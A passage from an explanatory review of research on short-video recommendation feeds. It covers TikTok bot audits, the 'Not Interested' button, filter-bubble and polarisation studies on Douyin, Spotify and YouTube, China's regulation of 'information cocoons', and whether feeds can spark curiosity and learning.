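| Both | 93 | 67% | −0.71 |

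The median donor in Zannettou's study would take less than a day to watch 66 videos and about a day and a half to watch 140. Food videos made up less than 4% of what each gaming bot saw. After amplification began, a gaming bot's next video was about gaming 68% of the time if the last one had been, and 67% if it had not. TikTok therefore mixed the gaming videos with other material instead of showing them in long runs.

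Variety fell as amplification rose, as the table's last column shows. The team measured variety as the number of different hashtags a bot saw, divided by the total number it saw. One gaming bot, whose feed was 55% gaming, saw 5,518 different hashtags among about 19,900. Another, whose feed was 92% gaming, saw 3,296 among about 21,200. Some of this fall is automatic, because videos on one subject tend to use the same hashtags. The bots' interests never changed, so these results show how the feed reacts to a fixed interest but not whether people's own choices narrow.

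The bots with two interests provide clearer evidence of a feedback loop. They treated gaming and food videos identically, but after amplification began, gaming made up about 49% of their videos on average and food only 18%. In three of the 14 feeds, one of the interests almost disappeared. One bot received 91% gaming and 2% food, and another received 81% food and less than 1% gaming. A person with two equal interests might also lose sight of one, but unlike these bots, they could search for it.

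Results also varied widely with the starting date. The two gaming bots that started on 4 June 2024 received 53% and 55% gaming videos, and the two that started on 26 July received 91% and 89%. For food, the June bots received about 37% and the July bots 82% and 85%. Bots that started in August fell between the two groups. These individual figures average higher than the shares in the table, perhaps because they leave out videos with no description or hashtags. The later bots ran a few days longer, but amplification starts so early that this can't explain such a large gap. TikTok's system, the supply of videos or the bots' own software may have changed during the summer.

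The team could not compare its bots with accounts that had no interests, because TikTok removed those accounts during the experiment.

### Why 67% and 30% to 50% are different measurements

The two studies counted different things, so their figures of 30% to 50% of videos at first and 67% by 2024 don't show that TikTok increasingly exploited users' interests.

Baumann and colleagues counted videos on one broad subject chosen in advance, while Vombatkere and colleagues counted videos on any subject that were connected to something in the viewer's own history. If a gaming bot has watched and liked several Minecraft videos and the feed then shows it a Fortnite video from a new creator, that video adds to the share Baumann and colleagues measured. Vombatkere's rule would label it "explore" unless it also carried a general hashtag such as #gaming. For a person who likes gardening, football and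 cooking, videos on all three can count as exploitation under Vombatkere's rule, but a count of gardening videos alone would miss most of them.

The viewers also differed greatly. A bot that likes every gaming video, replays it and follows its creator, while skipping nearly everything else, sends a far stronger and more consistent signal than a person does. Vombatkere's donors liked between 3% and 14% of their videos, depending on the group. The team also ran five bots that behaved at random, and the rule labelled 31% of their videos "exploit", compared with a little over half for real users. The amount of exploitation found in an audit depends heavily on how strong and consistent the viewer's signals are.

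The two studies also cover different periods. Vombatkere's figure covers only a user's first thousand videos, while most of Baumann's bots watched 2,000 to 3,500. The early stage, before the feed had identified the bots' interests, therefore made up a smaller share of their viewing.

Neither share shows how much TikTok explores in the sense its engineers would use. A new gaming video with few views, shown to a gaming enthusiast, is item exploration, but it is a match in Baumann's count. This may happen often, since the videos that matched the bots' interests tended to have fewer likes than the rest. A very popular comedy clip shown to the same person would count as unrelated, although the system may have predicted with high confidence that almost anybody would watch it.

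### An attempt to repeat the audits

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat Vombatkere's work and a 2022 bot study by Boeker and Urman. The work took about nine person-months over five months. The link to Vombatkere's code no longer worked, and Boeker and Urman's code lacked essential parts. TikTok had also changed the structure of its website, and changed it several more times during the replication. About one video in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up there.

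The earlier study had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had the most influence, especially when a bot watched a video for four times its length. They suggest that TikTok may have changed its system, but they also point to mistakes in the earlier work, such as some tests in which bots spent less time on the videos they were supposed to prefer than on the others.

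When they then asked TikTok for the data it held on their bots, they found that the viewing histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. TikTok's recommender may therefore have ignored the bots' likes and follows, which would make watching look like the stronger signal in their comparison.

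This may also matter for Baumann's results, since those bots used the website too. If TikTok ignored their likes and follows, replaying gaming videos and skipping the rest was enough to make their feeds two thirds gaming. The speed of amplification would then be more striking, because ordinary viewers can replay and skip videos without deciding to send a signal.

In the replication, the feeds of two bots that behaved identically had an average similarity of 10%, based on shared hashtags, compared with 35% in the 2022 study. Mosnar and colleagues take this drop as a sign that recommendations have become more diverse. But similarity also varied within their own audit. In their test of the effect of location, American accounts that behaved identically had similarities of 25% to 38%, so the drop may not reflect any change at TikTok.

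They also report that about 36% of videos matched their bots' interests, and say this is similar to Vombatkere's 30% to 50%. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because their list of interests included very common words such as "love", "fun" and "cat", and their measure counted any hashtag that contained a listed word. As described, it would count #vacation as a match for "cat".

The team is more convincing in its broader conclusion that a single audit's findings hold only for a short time. They repeated several tests during the two-month audit and got similar results, so their method seems stable over short periods. But Baumann found with bots that even a few weeks can make a large difference.

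### Skipping a video and pressing "Not Interested"

The audits described so far tested how a feed picks up an interest, but a viewer may also want the feed to drop one. To find TikTok's "Not Interested" button, viewers have to hold a finger on the video or open the sharing menu. Some users report that the button doesn't work.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's feed on cooking, fitness and sports betting. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones, which avoids the problem with likes on the website. They also copied an account's history by recording the messages the app sent to TikTok as a bot watched videos, altering them to appear to come from a new account, and sending them again. Several accounts could then start with the same history and behave differently afterward.

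In each run, a bot searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, finishing those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each made up 44.5% of the feed, and fitness 38%. For an account that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each. A viewer who can name a topic can therefore fill a large part of the feed with it in about two days of ordinary use.

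The team then tried to reverse this. In a preliminary test, they copied a cooking account and had the copies respond to cooking videos in three different ways for 200 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button returned the feed to roughly what a new account would see, while skipping only halved the amount of cooking content. This makes sense if the system treats a skip as weak evidence of dislike. The test may understate the button's effect, because the bots watched each video before rejecting it and so sent conflicting signals.

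The team then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching it for another 200, while matching accounts kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if the accounts that went back to watching then saw significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
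|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The table probably undercounts relapses because each account saw only 200 videos and the team set a strict threshold for significance. If one account saw 10 betting videos and the other 22, the test would not count the difference as a relapse. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics could also be due to chance.

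A relapse isn't obviously a fault, since the accounts had started watching the topic again, and a viewer whose interest in cooking returned would want the feed to respond. The case is different for someone trying to stop gambling who presses the button for several days and then gives in to one betting video after another. The feed receives the same signals from both people, and in some runs the recent watching outweighed the earlier rejections. A setting that blocked a topic until the viewer removed the block would help the second person without affecting the first. TikTok offers filters that block chosen keywords, but this study did not test them.

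Kaplan and colleagues do not apply their percentages to real users, who are less persistent than bots and usually have other interests that can replace the rejected topic. They also point out that a change can be statistically significant and still disappoint the person who pressed the button. For example, the button would count as working in this test even if someone who never wanted to see dieting videos again still got nine in every 200.

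### Which version of TikTok each study describes

Because TikTok changes so often, each result needs a date and a place.

| Study | When the feed was observed | Where | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vombatkere and colleagues | July 2020 to February 2022 | 52% of donors in Africa, 32% in North or Central America | Real users' records |
| Baumann and colleagues | June to August 2024 | United States | Bots on the website |
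| Mosnar and colleagues | January and February 2025 | United States, Germany, France, Romania and Ukraine | Bots on the website |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Bots in the mobile app |

The donors' locations are surprising, because Zannettou and colleagues had aimed their advertisements at people in the United States. They suspect that the payment attracted people in Africa. Their sample therefore doesn't represent any one country's users. The bots used intermediary servers to appear to be in the listed countries, but Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their servers were not where the provider said they were.

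Kaplan's paper came out in May 2026, but the team last consulted a web page it cites in May 2025, so the tests probably took place before then. Baumann's study appeared in a journal in February 2026, a year and a half after its last bot stopped.

These dates matter especially for the American app, because its ownership has changed. According to the news site MeriTalk, a January 2026 agreement required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to transfer control of its US operations and user data to a joint venture whose lead investors are Oracle, MGX and Silver Lake. In a legal opinion of 16 July 2026, the US Justice Department (2026) said the new company "has revised the content-recommendation algorithm". The department was addressing whether federal employees may use TikTok on government devices, and it described the revision as a way to protect government information, so the opinion is evidence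 that the software changed but not that viewers now see a different mix of videos.

Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* says that the new company will retrain the algorithm on American users' data, while ByteDance keeps the underlying intellectual property. It also says that many details are not public. Retraining could well change what Americans see, since the algorithm would no longer learn from similar viewers abroad.

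As far as is known, none of the four studies observed the American feed after the transfer, so their US figures describe the system that ByteDance ran. Repeating Baumann's experiment only in the United States would not show whether the new owners have changed the feed, because the original results shifted by more than 30 percentage points within one summer. A better test would be to run identical bots simultaneously for several months in the United States and in a country where ByteDance still controls the app.

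## Whether recommendations narrow what people watch

In the TikTok audits, bots that favoured gaming soon had feeds that were about two thirds gaming. Many people would call that narrow, but the claim that recommendations narrow people can mean three things. Suppose a new user's feed mixes cooking, football and astronomy. The feed may drop football and astronomy and cover fewer topics. It may keep all three but show only sourdough under cooking, and so cover fewer subtopics. Or the user may change, by losing interest in astronomy or becoming more fixed in an opinion.

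One kind of narrowing can happen without another. A feed can cover fewer topics but more subtopics, and someone can watch one-sided videos for months without changing their mind. "Narrower" also needs a comparison. A person's viewing may be narrower than it was last year, than other people's, or than it would have been without personalised recommendations. Only the last comparison shows the recommender system's effect, and it is the hardest to make.

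### Fewer topics but more subtopics

Sukiennik, Gao and Li (2024), in *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, recorded for a year what 400,000 people watched on a leading Chinese short-video platform that they had all joined on the same day. The platform sorts videos into 58 broad topics, 326 subtopics and 512 narrower subjects. For each week, they calculated the share of categories at each level that a person had watched. A filter bubble is narrow exposure that a recommender system produces, and they call it "deep" if the narrowing happens inside a topic, as when a sports fan ends up seeing only one football team.

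Sukiennik and colleagues found little sign of deep filter bubbles. The number of broad topics that people watched fell towards the end of the year, but the number of subtopics held steady and then rose, and the number of narrower subjects hardly changed. They suggest that the system learns which broad topics a person prefers, such as games over films and music, and then offers more genres of game.

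The figures for the narrower subjects can't show much. The data contain 400 million views, about 1,000 per person, or 19 a week. Nineteen videos can cover at most 4% of 512 subjects, so the measured share could not change much. The formula also doesn't adjust for how much people watch, so anyone who watches less will seem to have narrower interests.

The fall in broad topics is harder to explain away, but its cause is uncertain. Everyone joined on the same day, so they all reached their fortieth week on the platform in the same calendar week. If the platform changed its system that autumn, the effect would look just like a slow effect of using the app. The data also leave out videos that people skipped immediately, so they record what people watched rather than what the feed offered.

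Another of the team's measures has a more basic flaw. It counts a person as being in a filter bubble if they watched fewer categories that week than the median user. Apart from ties, half of all users are always below the median. If every feed lost half its categories, the share of people in a bubble would barely change. So we can learn almost nothing about whether feeds narrowed from the finding that this share stayed largely constant over the year.

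### Imitation viewers on three Chinese platforms

In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate real people more closely than the TikTok bots had. They recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos in total, had an automated interviewer ask them about their habits, and trained a model to predict how long each person would watch a given video. They then ran the two imitation viewers on new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. After 800 videos, the number of different categories in each stretch of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one viewer and 40% for the other.

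The imitation viewers' tastes were fixed, so the drop in variety must have come from the feed. But a new account's feed is unusually varied because the system is still testing what the person likes. The drop shows exploration giving way to exploitation, and the feed may still have been at least as varied as what these two people would have chosen for themselves.

The model also imitated viewer B only roughly. Its predictions of B's viewing time were off by 19 seconds on average, and B's average viewing time was 22 seconds. A general-purpose language model without the special training did equally well by this measure.

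Zhao and colleagues also tested how easily a viewer could get out of a bubble. Each imitation viewer watched 400 videos with its usual behaviour, then 400 with that behaviour reversed, quickly leaving the kinds of video it had previously watched longest. They compared the mix of categories in the two halves using a score that is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

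| Platform | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of viewer A's feed, and music became the most common subject. The feeds therefore responded, though Douyin's hardly changed for viewer B.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because chance alone produces a score above zero. If a platform had 100 equally common categories and ignored the viewer, two batches of 400 videos would still differ by about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues give no such baseline, and two viewers are too few to rank three platforms.

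### What else can narrow a person's viewing

Even a well-measured fall in variety over time may not be caused by the algorithm. New users often sample widely before they settle on favourites, as people do with a new library or television service. They may also watch less as the novelty wears off, and fewer videos usually cover fewer topics.

An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning similar new users to two feeds and counting the topics they watch each week. The invented figures below illustrate such an experiment.

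| Feed | First month | Twelfth month | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 12 topics | 8 topics | −4 |
| Not personalised | 12 topics | 9 topics | −3 |

A researcher who saw only the first row would blame the algorithm for the loss of four topics, but it caused the loss of only one. If the number of topics had fallen further in the second row than in the first, personalisation would have widened people's viewing.

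The viewer's choices and the algorithm's are also hard to separate because the algorithm learns from the viewer. The 30 students in the *WatchLens* experiment typically watched for about 18 minutes per visit when suggestions were similar to the current video, and 12 minutes when they were varied. A feed designed to maximize watch time would learn from these students to suggest similar videos, so its suggestions would reflect both the designers' goal and the students' behavior.

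### Chosen and recommended listening on Spotify

Spotify is a useful comparison because its users both search for music and accept recommendations. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined 28 days of listening by more than 100 million people. They mapped every song so that songs often found on the same playlists were close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. Simply counting songs would miss that two Beatles songs are more alike than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

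The vast majority of users heard less varied music through recommendations than when they chose it themselves. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also shifted from recommendations towards their own collections.

Neither finding shows that recommendations narrow taste. A person might put on a radio station built around one song when they want more of the same, and search when they want a change. Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether recommendations narrow what people play or people choose them when they want less variety. Their "recommended" category also includes playlists by human editors, so it doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect. Each person's variety was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart, which suggests that much of it depends on the listener.

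In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row of ten suggested podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the treatment group, a model chose the podcasts based on each person's music listening.

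| Measure | Effect of personalised suggestions |
|---|---|
| Podcasts played per user | +28.9% |
| Users who played at least one | +36.3% |
| Variety per person, among those who played any | −11.5% |
| Variety per person, among all users | +21.2% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

Variety here means the entropy of a person's listening across 13 podcast categories, the measure of spread used in Google's 2021 experiment. It is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who splits their listening equally between comedy and news.

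Both figures for variety per person are right because they average over different groups. Variety per listener fell 11.5%, but personalisation also led to 36.3% more listeners. People who play no podcasts score 0 in the average over all users, so turning many of them into listeners outweighed the fall, and that average rose by about 21%.

The fall in variety among listeners comes from comparing different sets of people, because personalisation changed who listened. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, using age, gender and length of membership to predict who they were likely to be. Variety fell by about the same amount for them. The estimate depends on how well those three facts identify such people, but it makes it less likely that the fall came only from a change in the audience.

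The category labels are a bigger problem. A podcast can have several labels, and the researchers split each play equally among them. A person who played one podcast labelled both "Comedy" and "Stories" scores 0.69, while someone who played one labelled only "Comedy" scores 0. The people personalisation drew in played about 1.5 podcasts each on average. With so few plays, part of the fall could come from the personalised suggestions having fewer labels, and Holtz and colleagues say they can't measure how much.

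The control group also got recommendations, but of popular podcasts. The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that matching podcasts to people's tastes gave each listener a slightly narrower selection than a list of popular ones would have.

At the same time, listeners became less like one another, and plays spread more evenly across podcasts. By contrast, Holtz and colleagues discuss an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left each person's variety the same or higher but made purchases across the whole site less diverse. This could happen if four people who each liked something different all added the same popular item. Recommendations can therefore narrow what individuals watch or hear while broadening what the public as a whole does, or the reverse.

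The personalised suggestions may also have affected what people looked for themselves, but the evidence is weak. Podcasts played from other parts of the app, such as search, were 3.3% less varied among people who played any there. All the effects shrank quickly or disappeared after the two weeks. By then the two groups were seeing the same thing again, because Spotify briefly removed the row of suggestions and later gave everyone the personalised version. The effects of months of personalised suggestions remain unknown.

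### Political videos on YouTube

Researchers have studied YouTube mainly because of a more serious worry, that its recommendations lead people towards extreme political views. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's choices. They took 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included varying amounts of far-right video.

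For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from that list, and the third picked at random from the homepage.

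The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and larger for people with more far-right video in their history. It did not change over the 60 videos, so the recommendations did not steadily lead the bots towards the extremes. An extra test on histories with mostly far-left news gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating influence.

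The results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extreme videos, but weaker evidence that recommendations don't matter to people who already want such videos. Suppose a homepage offers 15 videos, two of them far-right. A bot that picks at random will choose one of those two 13% of the time, while a viewer who wants them may choose one every time. The bot's viewing would be more moderate than the viewer's even if YouTube had suggested every far-right video the viewer watched. Someone would have to remove those suggestions to find out what the viewer would watch without them.

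A second experiment tested how fast YouTube adapts when tastes change. Bots copied far-right viewers for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to copying a centrist. About 30 videos after the switch, the suggestions beside each video were as neutral as a centrist's, however long the earlier history had been. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch. Bots that kept copying a far-right viewer continued to get suggestions almost as partisan as before.

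These bots fit several months of viewing into two or three days. They ran in early 2023, after YouTube began recommending less borderline content in 2019. The team measured political slant, not the range of topics, so the result doesn't show whether topics such as astronomy disappear from a YouTube viewer's feed.

Hosseinmardi's study used bots, so it could not measure changes in people's opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested people's opinions in four experiments with 8,883 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on gun control or the minimum wage.

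In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose the next from four suggestions, until they had watched up to five videos. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the others, the suggestions were evenly split. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and again immediately afterwards. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

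Compared with balanced suggestions, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. The effects on opinions were mostly too small to detect, except in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who began with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the participants moving one step on every five-point question.

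In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos instead of choosing their own. The sequence either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and this also had no substantial effect on opinions.

The method could detect changes of opinion. Moderates who began with a liberal video ended up with different views from moderates who began with a conservative one, and this difference was two or three times the smallest effect of the suggestions that the experiments could reliably detect. The sessions were also long for persuasion research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of similar experiments in one leading journal and found that the typical participant saw persuasive material for less than two minutes. Participants in their own experiments watched for 23 minutes on average.

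But 23 minutes is short compared with the months of daily viewing that worry critics of feeds. A feedback loop also needs time. This site based its suggestions on the last video, not on a growing record of the viewer. On Luo's platform in China, by contrast, the mix of videos in people's feeds was still different weeks after the sleep-reminder campaign.

Short experiments can also overestimate lasting effects, because a questionnaire given right after the videos may detect a change that would disappear within a week.

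The choice of issues also matters, because many Americans already have firm views on gun control, and Liu and colleagues accept that opinions on less familiar subjects may move more easily. For ethical reasons, they left out topics such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are among the examples critics of YouTube raise most often. An average over thousands of people can also hide a strong effect on a few.

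These experiments also could not show whether anyone's interests narrowed, because every participant watched videos on a single policy issue. A person's opinion on the minimum wage could stay the same for a year while their feed lost every topic except politics.

### Paying people to switch personalisation off

A longer and more direct test is to remove the personalised feed from people who use it every day, as a team based mainly at Peking University did on Douyin. The registered plan had about 75 people in each of three groups (Gao, 2022, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*). For four weeks, one group used Douyin as usual, another logged out so that the app could not personalise their videos, and a third did not use it.

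*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a summary of the results, reports that people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less after the four weeks. They also rated their work or study as more efficient and thought worse of the app. Those who had given up the app altogether returned to their old level of use and had worse mental health than the control group. Polarisation of opinion did not change in either group.

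With 75 people per group, a standard test reliably detects only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and four weeks without personalisation could easily change opinions by less than that.

The team planned to repeat the study with more people, 250 in each group, starting in December 2024. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes the plan. Participants would earn 10 yuan, about $1.40, for each week in which they followed the instructions, and a computer program would check eight times a day whether they had logged in. The team has not posted results in the trial registry.

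Neither plan includes a measure of variety. The researchers recorded time on Douyin, mood, mental skills and opinions on matters such as whether governments should put the environment or economic growth first, but not which videos people watched. Even if carried out perfectly, the experiment would not show whether Douyin's personalisation narrows viewing.

Nino Gugushvili reports a similar two-week experiment on TikTok in the European Union. Among 612 people, turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps. In both the Chinese and the European tests, personalisation seems to affect how much people use the app more clearly than what they believe.

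### China's campaign against information cocoons

In China, the public debate is usually about "information cocoons". Sukiennik and colleagues use the term for repeated exposure to similar topics on a platform, whether the user or the recommender system causes it. They call it a filter bubble when the system is responsible. A regulator who wants to end cocoons may therefore be trying to change people's habits as well as companies' software.

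In November 2024, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign to correct what it saw as problems with recommendation algorithms on large platforms. By May 2025, according to Dou (2025), in *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down*, Douyin had added a page where people can see what they recently watched and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had added an "Explore More" button meant to take people out of their usual content with one tap. The regulator said that Kuaishou, Bilibili, Weibo and WeChat had also improved features meant to widen the range of content, give users more choice and make the algorithms more transparent.

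Most of the changes the announcement describes in any detail are controls that users have to find and use. They can help someone who already feels stuck, but not someone who hasn't noticed what is missing. The exploration in Google's experiments, by contrast, reached viewers without any action on their part.

A regulatory official acknowledged some of this in May 2025, saying that people did not use the features effectively, some recommended content was of low quality and feeds still fell short of what the public expected. The official promised regular inspections. Dou's article gives no figures for how many people used the new controls or how their feeds changed, and there seems to be no independent measurement of the campaign's effect. Zhao's audit, published eight months after the announcement, found narrowing on Bilibili, but it can't show whether the changes helped because there is no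 matching audit from before the campaign.

Douyin also has a switch that turns off personalised recommendations. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a test with 1,200 users, some of whom would read that switching personalisation off can reduce overuse and broaden their sources of information. They planned to check screenshots to see who used the switch, and to ask about people's preferences for different video topics. The study comes closer to the question because it would cover changes in taste, though only as people describe them. The team has posted no results. Douyin could compare the topics people watch before and after they use the switch, since it already holds the viewing records.

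## Whether a feed can teach what a learner could not search for

Critics of feeds worry about the topics that drop out of them, while defenders point to the topics that feeds introduce, especially those a viewer could not have named in a search. They argue that beginners often lack the words to search for what they don't know, but a feed relies only on behaviour, so it can show them the missing topic without a request.

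### Searching without the right word

The idea that beginners lack the words to search for what they need is much older than video feeds. In 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued that people turn to a search system because of an "anomalous state of knowledge", in which they recognise a gap in what they know about a topic but usually can't specify what would fill it. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks used this idea in *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982) to criticise the search systems of their day, which returned the documents that most closely matched the request. They argued that a request describes what someone doesn't know, while a document sets out what its author does know, so there is little reason to expect the two to look alike.

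They tested the idea by interviewing 35 people about the problems that had led them to look for information, and judged that ordinary matching would have suited only two. They assessed how people described their problems and did not count failed searches, but the result supports the claim that people often lack the right words.

Oddy had already built an experimental system, THOMAS, that needed no query. It showed people documents and used their reactions to decide what to show next, roughly as a feed uses watching and skipping. One large difference is that the people in Belkin's theory know they have a problem, while someone scrolling through a feed may have no question at all.

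*The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about a subject perceives no gap, so they have no reason to search and don't know what to type. A feed could help by making them aware of the gap.

Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led search and recommendations at YouTube, makes a similar case in a post for the company. After he watched an old university football clip, YouTube recommended other highlights from his youth. "Without recommendations, I would never have known these videos were available," he writes. In an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he had worked at YouTube for seven years before learning that he could watch his team's 1970s games on the site.

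But Goodrow knew his team's name and could have searched for it at any time. It hadn't occurred to him that anyone had uploaded the games. He also says that a YouTube channel got his son through a linear algebra class, but the class had already given his son the name of the subject. Both stories show that recommendations help people find videos they don't know exist, which is useful but much easier than introducing them to a topic they couldn't have named.

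Fridman, the interviewer, gives a better example. He mostly watched technical lectures until YouTube suggested a video about why 96 million black balls were floating on a reservoir. He wondered why YouTube had suggested it, watched it to the end and began following the channel. He could hardly have searched for the balls if he hadn't heard of them.

### From bridges to resonance

Suppose Ruth likes videos about how engineers build bridges and has never come across the word "resonance". A bridge that can sway has a natural frequency, the rate at which it swings after a single push. Repeated pushes at that rate add up, so a small force can produce a large swing. This is resonance, and it is why engineers care about how people walk across a footbridge.

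Before a feed can introduce Ruth to a subject she could not search for, someone must have made a suitable video, and the system must connect that video with her history. Goodrow says that YouTube measures how likely the viewers of one group of videos are to watch a very different group. If many people who watch bridge videos also watch physics videos, the system can connect the two without any information about what the subjects have in common. A language model can suggest the connection before many people have watched both, and viewers of Google's feed were more likely to watch such suggestions than familiar ones when the suggestions passed the ranking model.

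The video must also differ from what Ruth already watches, but not by too much. Goodrow says that a video picked at random from YouTube's billions probably wouldn't be in the viewer's language. His team looks for something "not too similar" to past viewing that the person is still likely to watch, and he calls this balance quite challenging to find.

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, turn Loewenstein's theory into a score for finding it. The score uses three quantities:

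- the gap, which is the distance between the video and a summary of the person's viewing history
- the context, from 0 to 1, which measures how much the person has watched that is close to this particular video
- the reference gap, which is the average gap of the videos the person has watched, with recent ones counting more

Curiosity rises with the gap up to a point that depends on the context and the reference gap, then falls. Ruth also watches gardening and football, so a video on resonance in bridges and one on medieval tax law could be equally far from her average taste. Earlier measures of unexpectedness would give them the same score. Li and Tuzhilin's measure gives the resonance video a higher score, because she has watched many videos close to it and none close to tax law.

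They tested the score for a month in 2021 on one of Asia's largest video platforms, with 516,201 people. Adding it to the existing ranking raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share they watched to the end by 1.97 points. Viewing time also rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. That is 71 minutes per hundred recommendations, but 2.75 extra clicks on videos averaging about three minutes would add only about 8. The larger figure may include whatever people watched next.

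The score worked better for people with longer viewing histories, as the theory predicts, since they have more knowledge around which to notice a gap. But any recommender system also predicts better for people it has more data on. The score also treats viewing as knowledge, so a retired structural engineer who watches bridge videos for pleasure could get the same score as Ruth for the resonance video, although it would teach the engineer nothing. The experiment measured clicks and viewing, not learning, so it shows only that the score can find videos people want to open.

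If Ruth does watch the bridge video, how much it helps her depends largely on whether the presenter says the word "resonance." Once she knows the word, she can search for the topic herself and no longer needs the feed to find it.

### What should come after the first video

Knowing the word is a small part of understanding the idea. Ruth also needs to learn about natural frequency and, later, damping, the loss of energy that makes a swing gradually come to rest. The order matters, and she needs practice. The table shows four videos a feed might offer her next, with invented probabilities that she would finish each.

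| Next video | Chance that Ruth finishes it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Another bridge swaying in the wind | 70% | Almost nothing |
| Why a playground swing goes higher when the pushes are well timed | 50% | Natural frequency |
| How engineers stop a tall building from swaying | 45% | Damping, if she understands natural frequency |
| A problem about walkers on a footbridge | 15% | Practice |

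A feed that ranks by completion would start with the bridge and might never reach the problem, whereas a teacher would start with the swing and make sure Ruth got to it.

The problem might read, "Walkers take two steps a second. Which sideways frequency should worry the designer of a footbridge?" The answer is one swing a second, because the left and right feet push in opposite directions and a push to the same side returns only once a second. Many people who understand that the rates must match will still answer two. Ruth could finish several videos on resonance and make this mistake, and a feed that asks no questions could not detect it.

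Behaviour is also a poor guide to what a learner needs. Ruth may skip the swing video because it is too easy for her or because it is too hard, and the skip doesn't show which. A teacher would respond to the two cases in opposite ways.

### How people come across educational videos

Few people seem to open a video app mainly to study. Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025. Of those who used TikTok, 96% gave entertainment as a reason and 82% called it a major reason. The figure was 58% for product reviews and 45% for news. Learning was not among the seven reasons reported, so the survey can't show how often teenagers come across lessons there. The results also don't weaken the argument for feeds, because people who come for fun and learn something by accident are the ones who wouldn't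 have searched. Of the TikTok users, 29% said the app hurt their productivity, 16% said it helped and 54% said it did neither.

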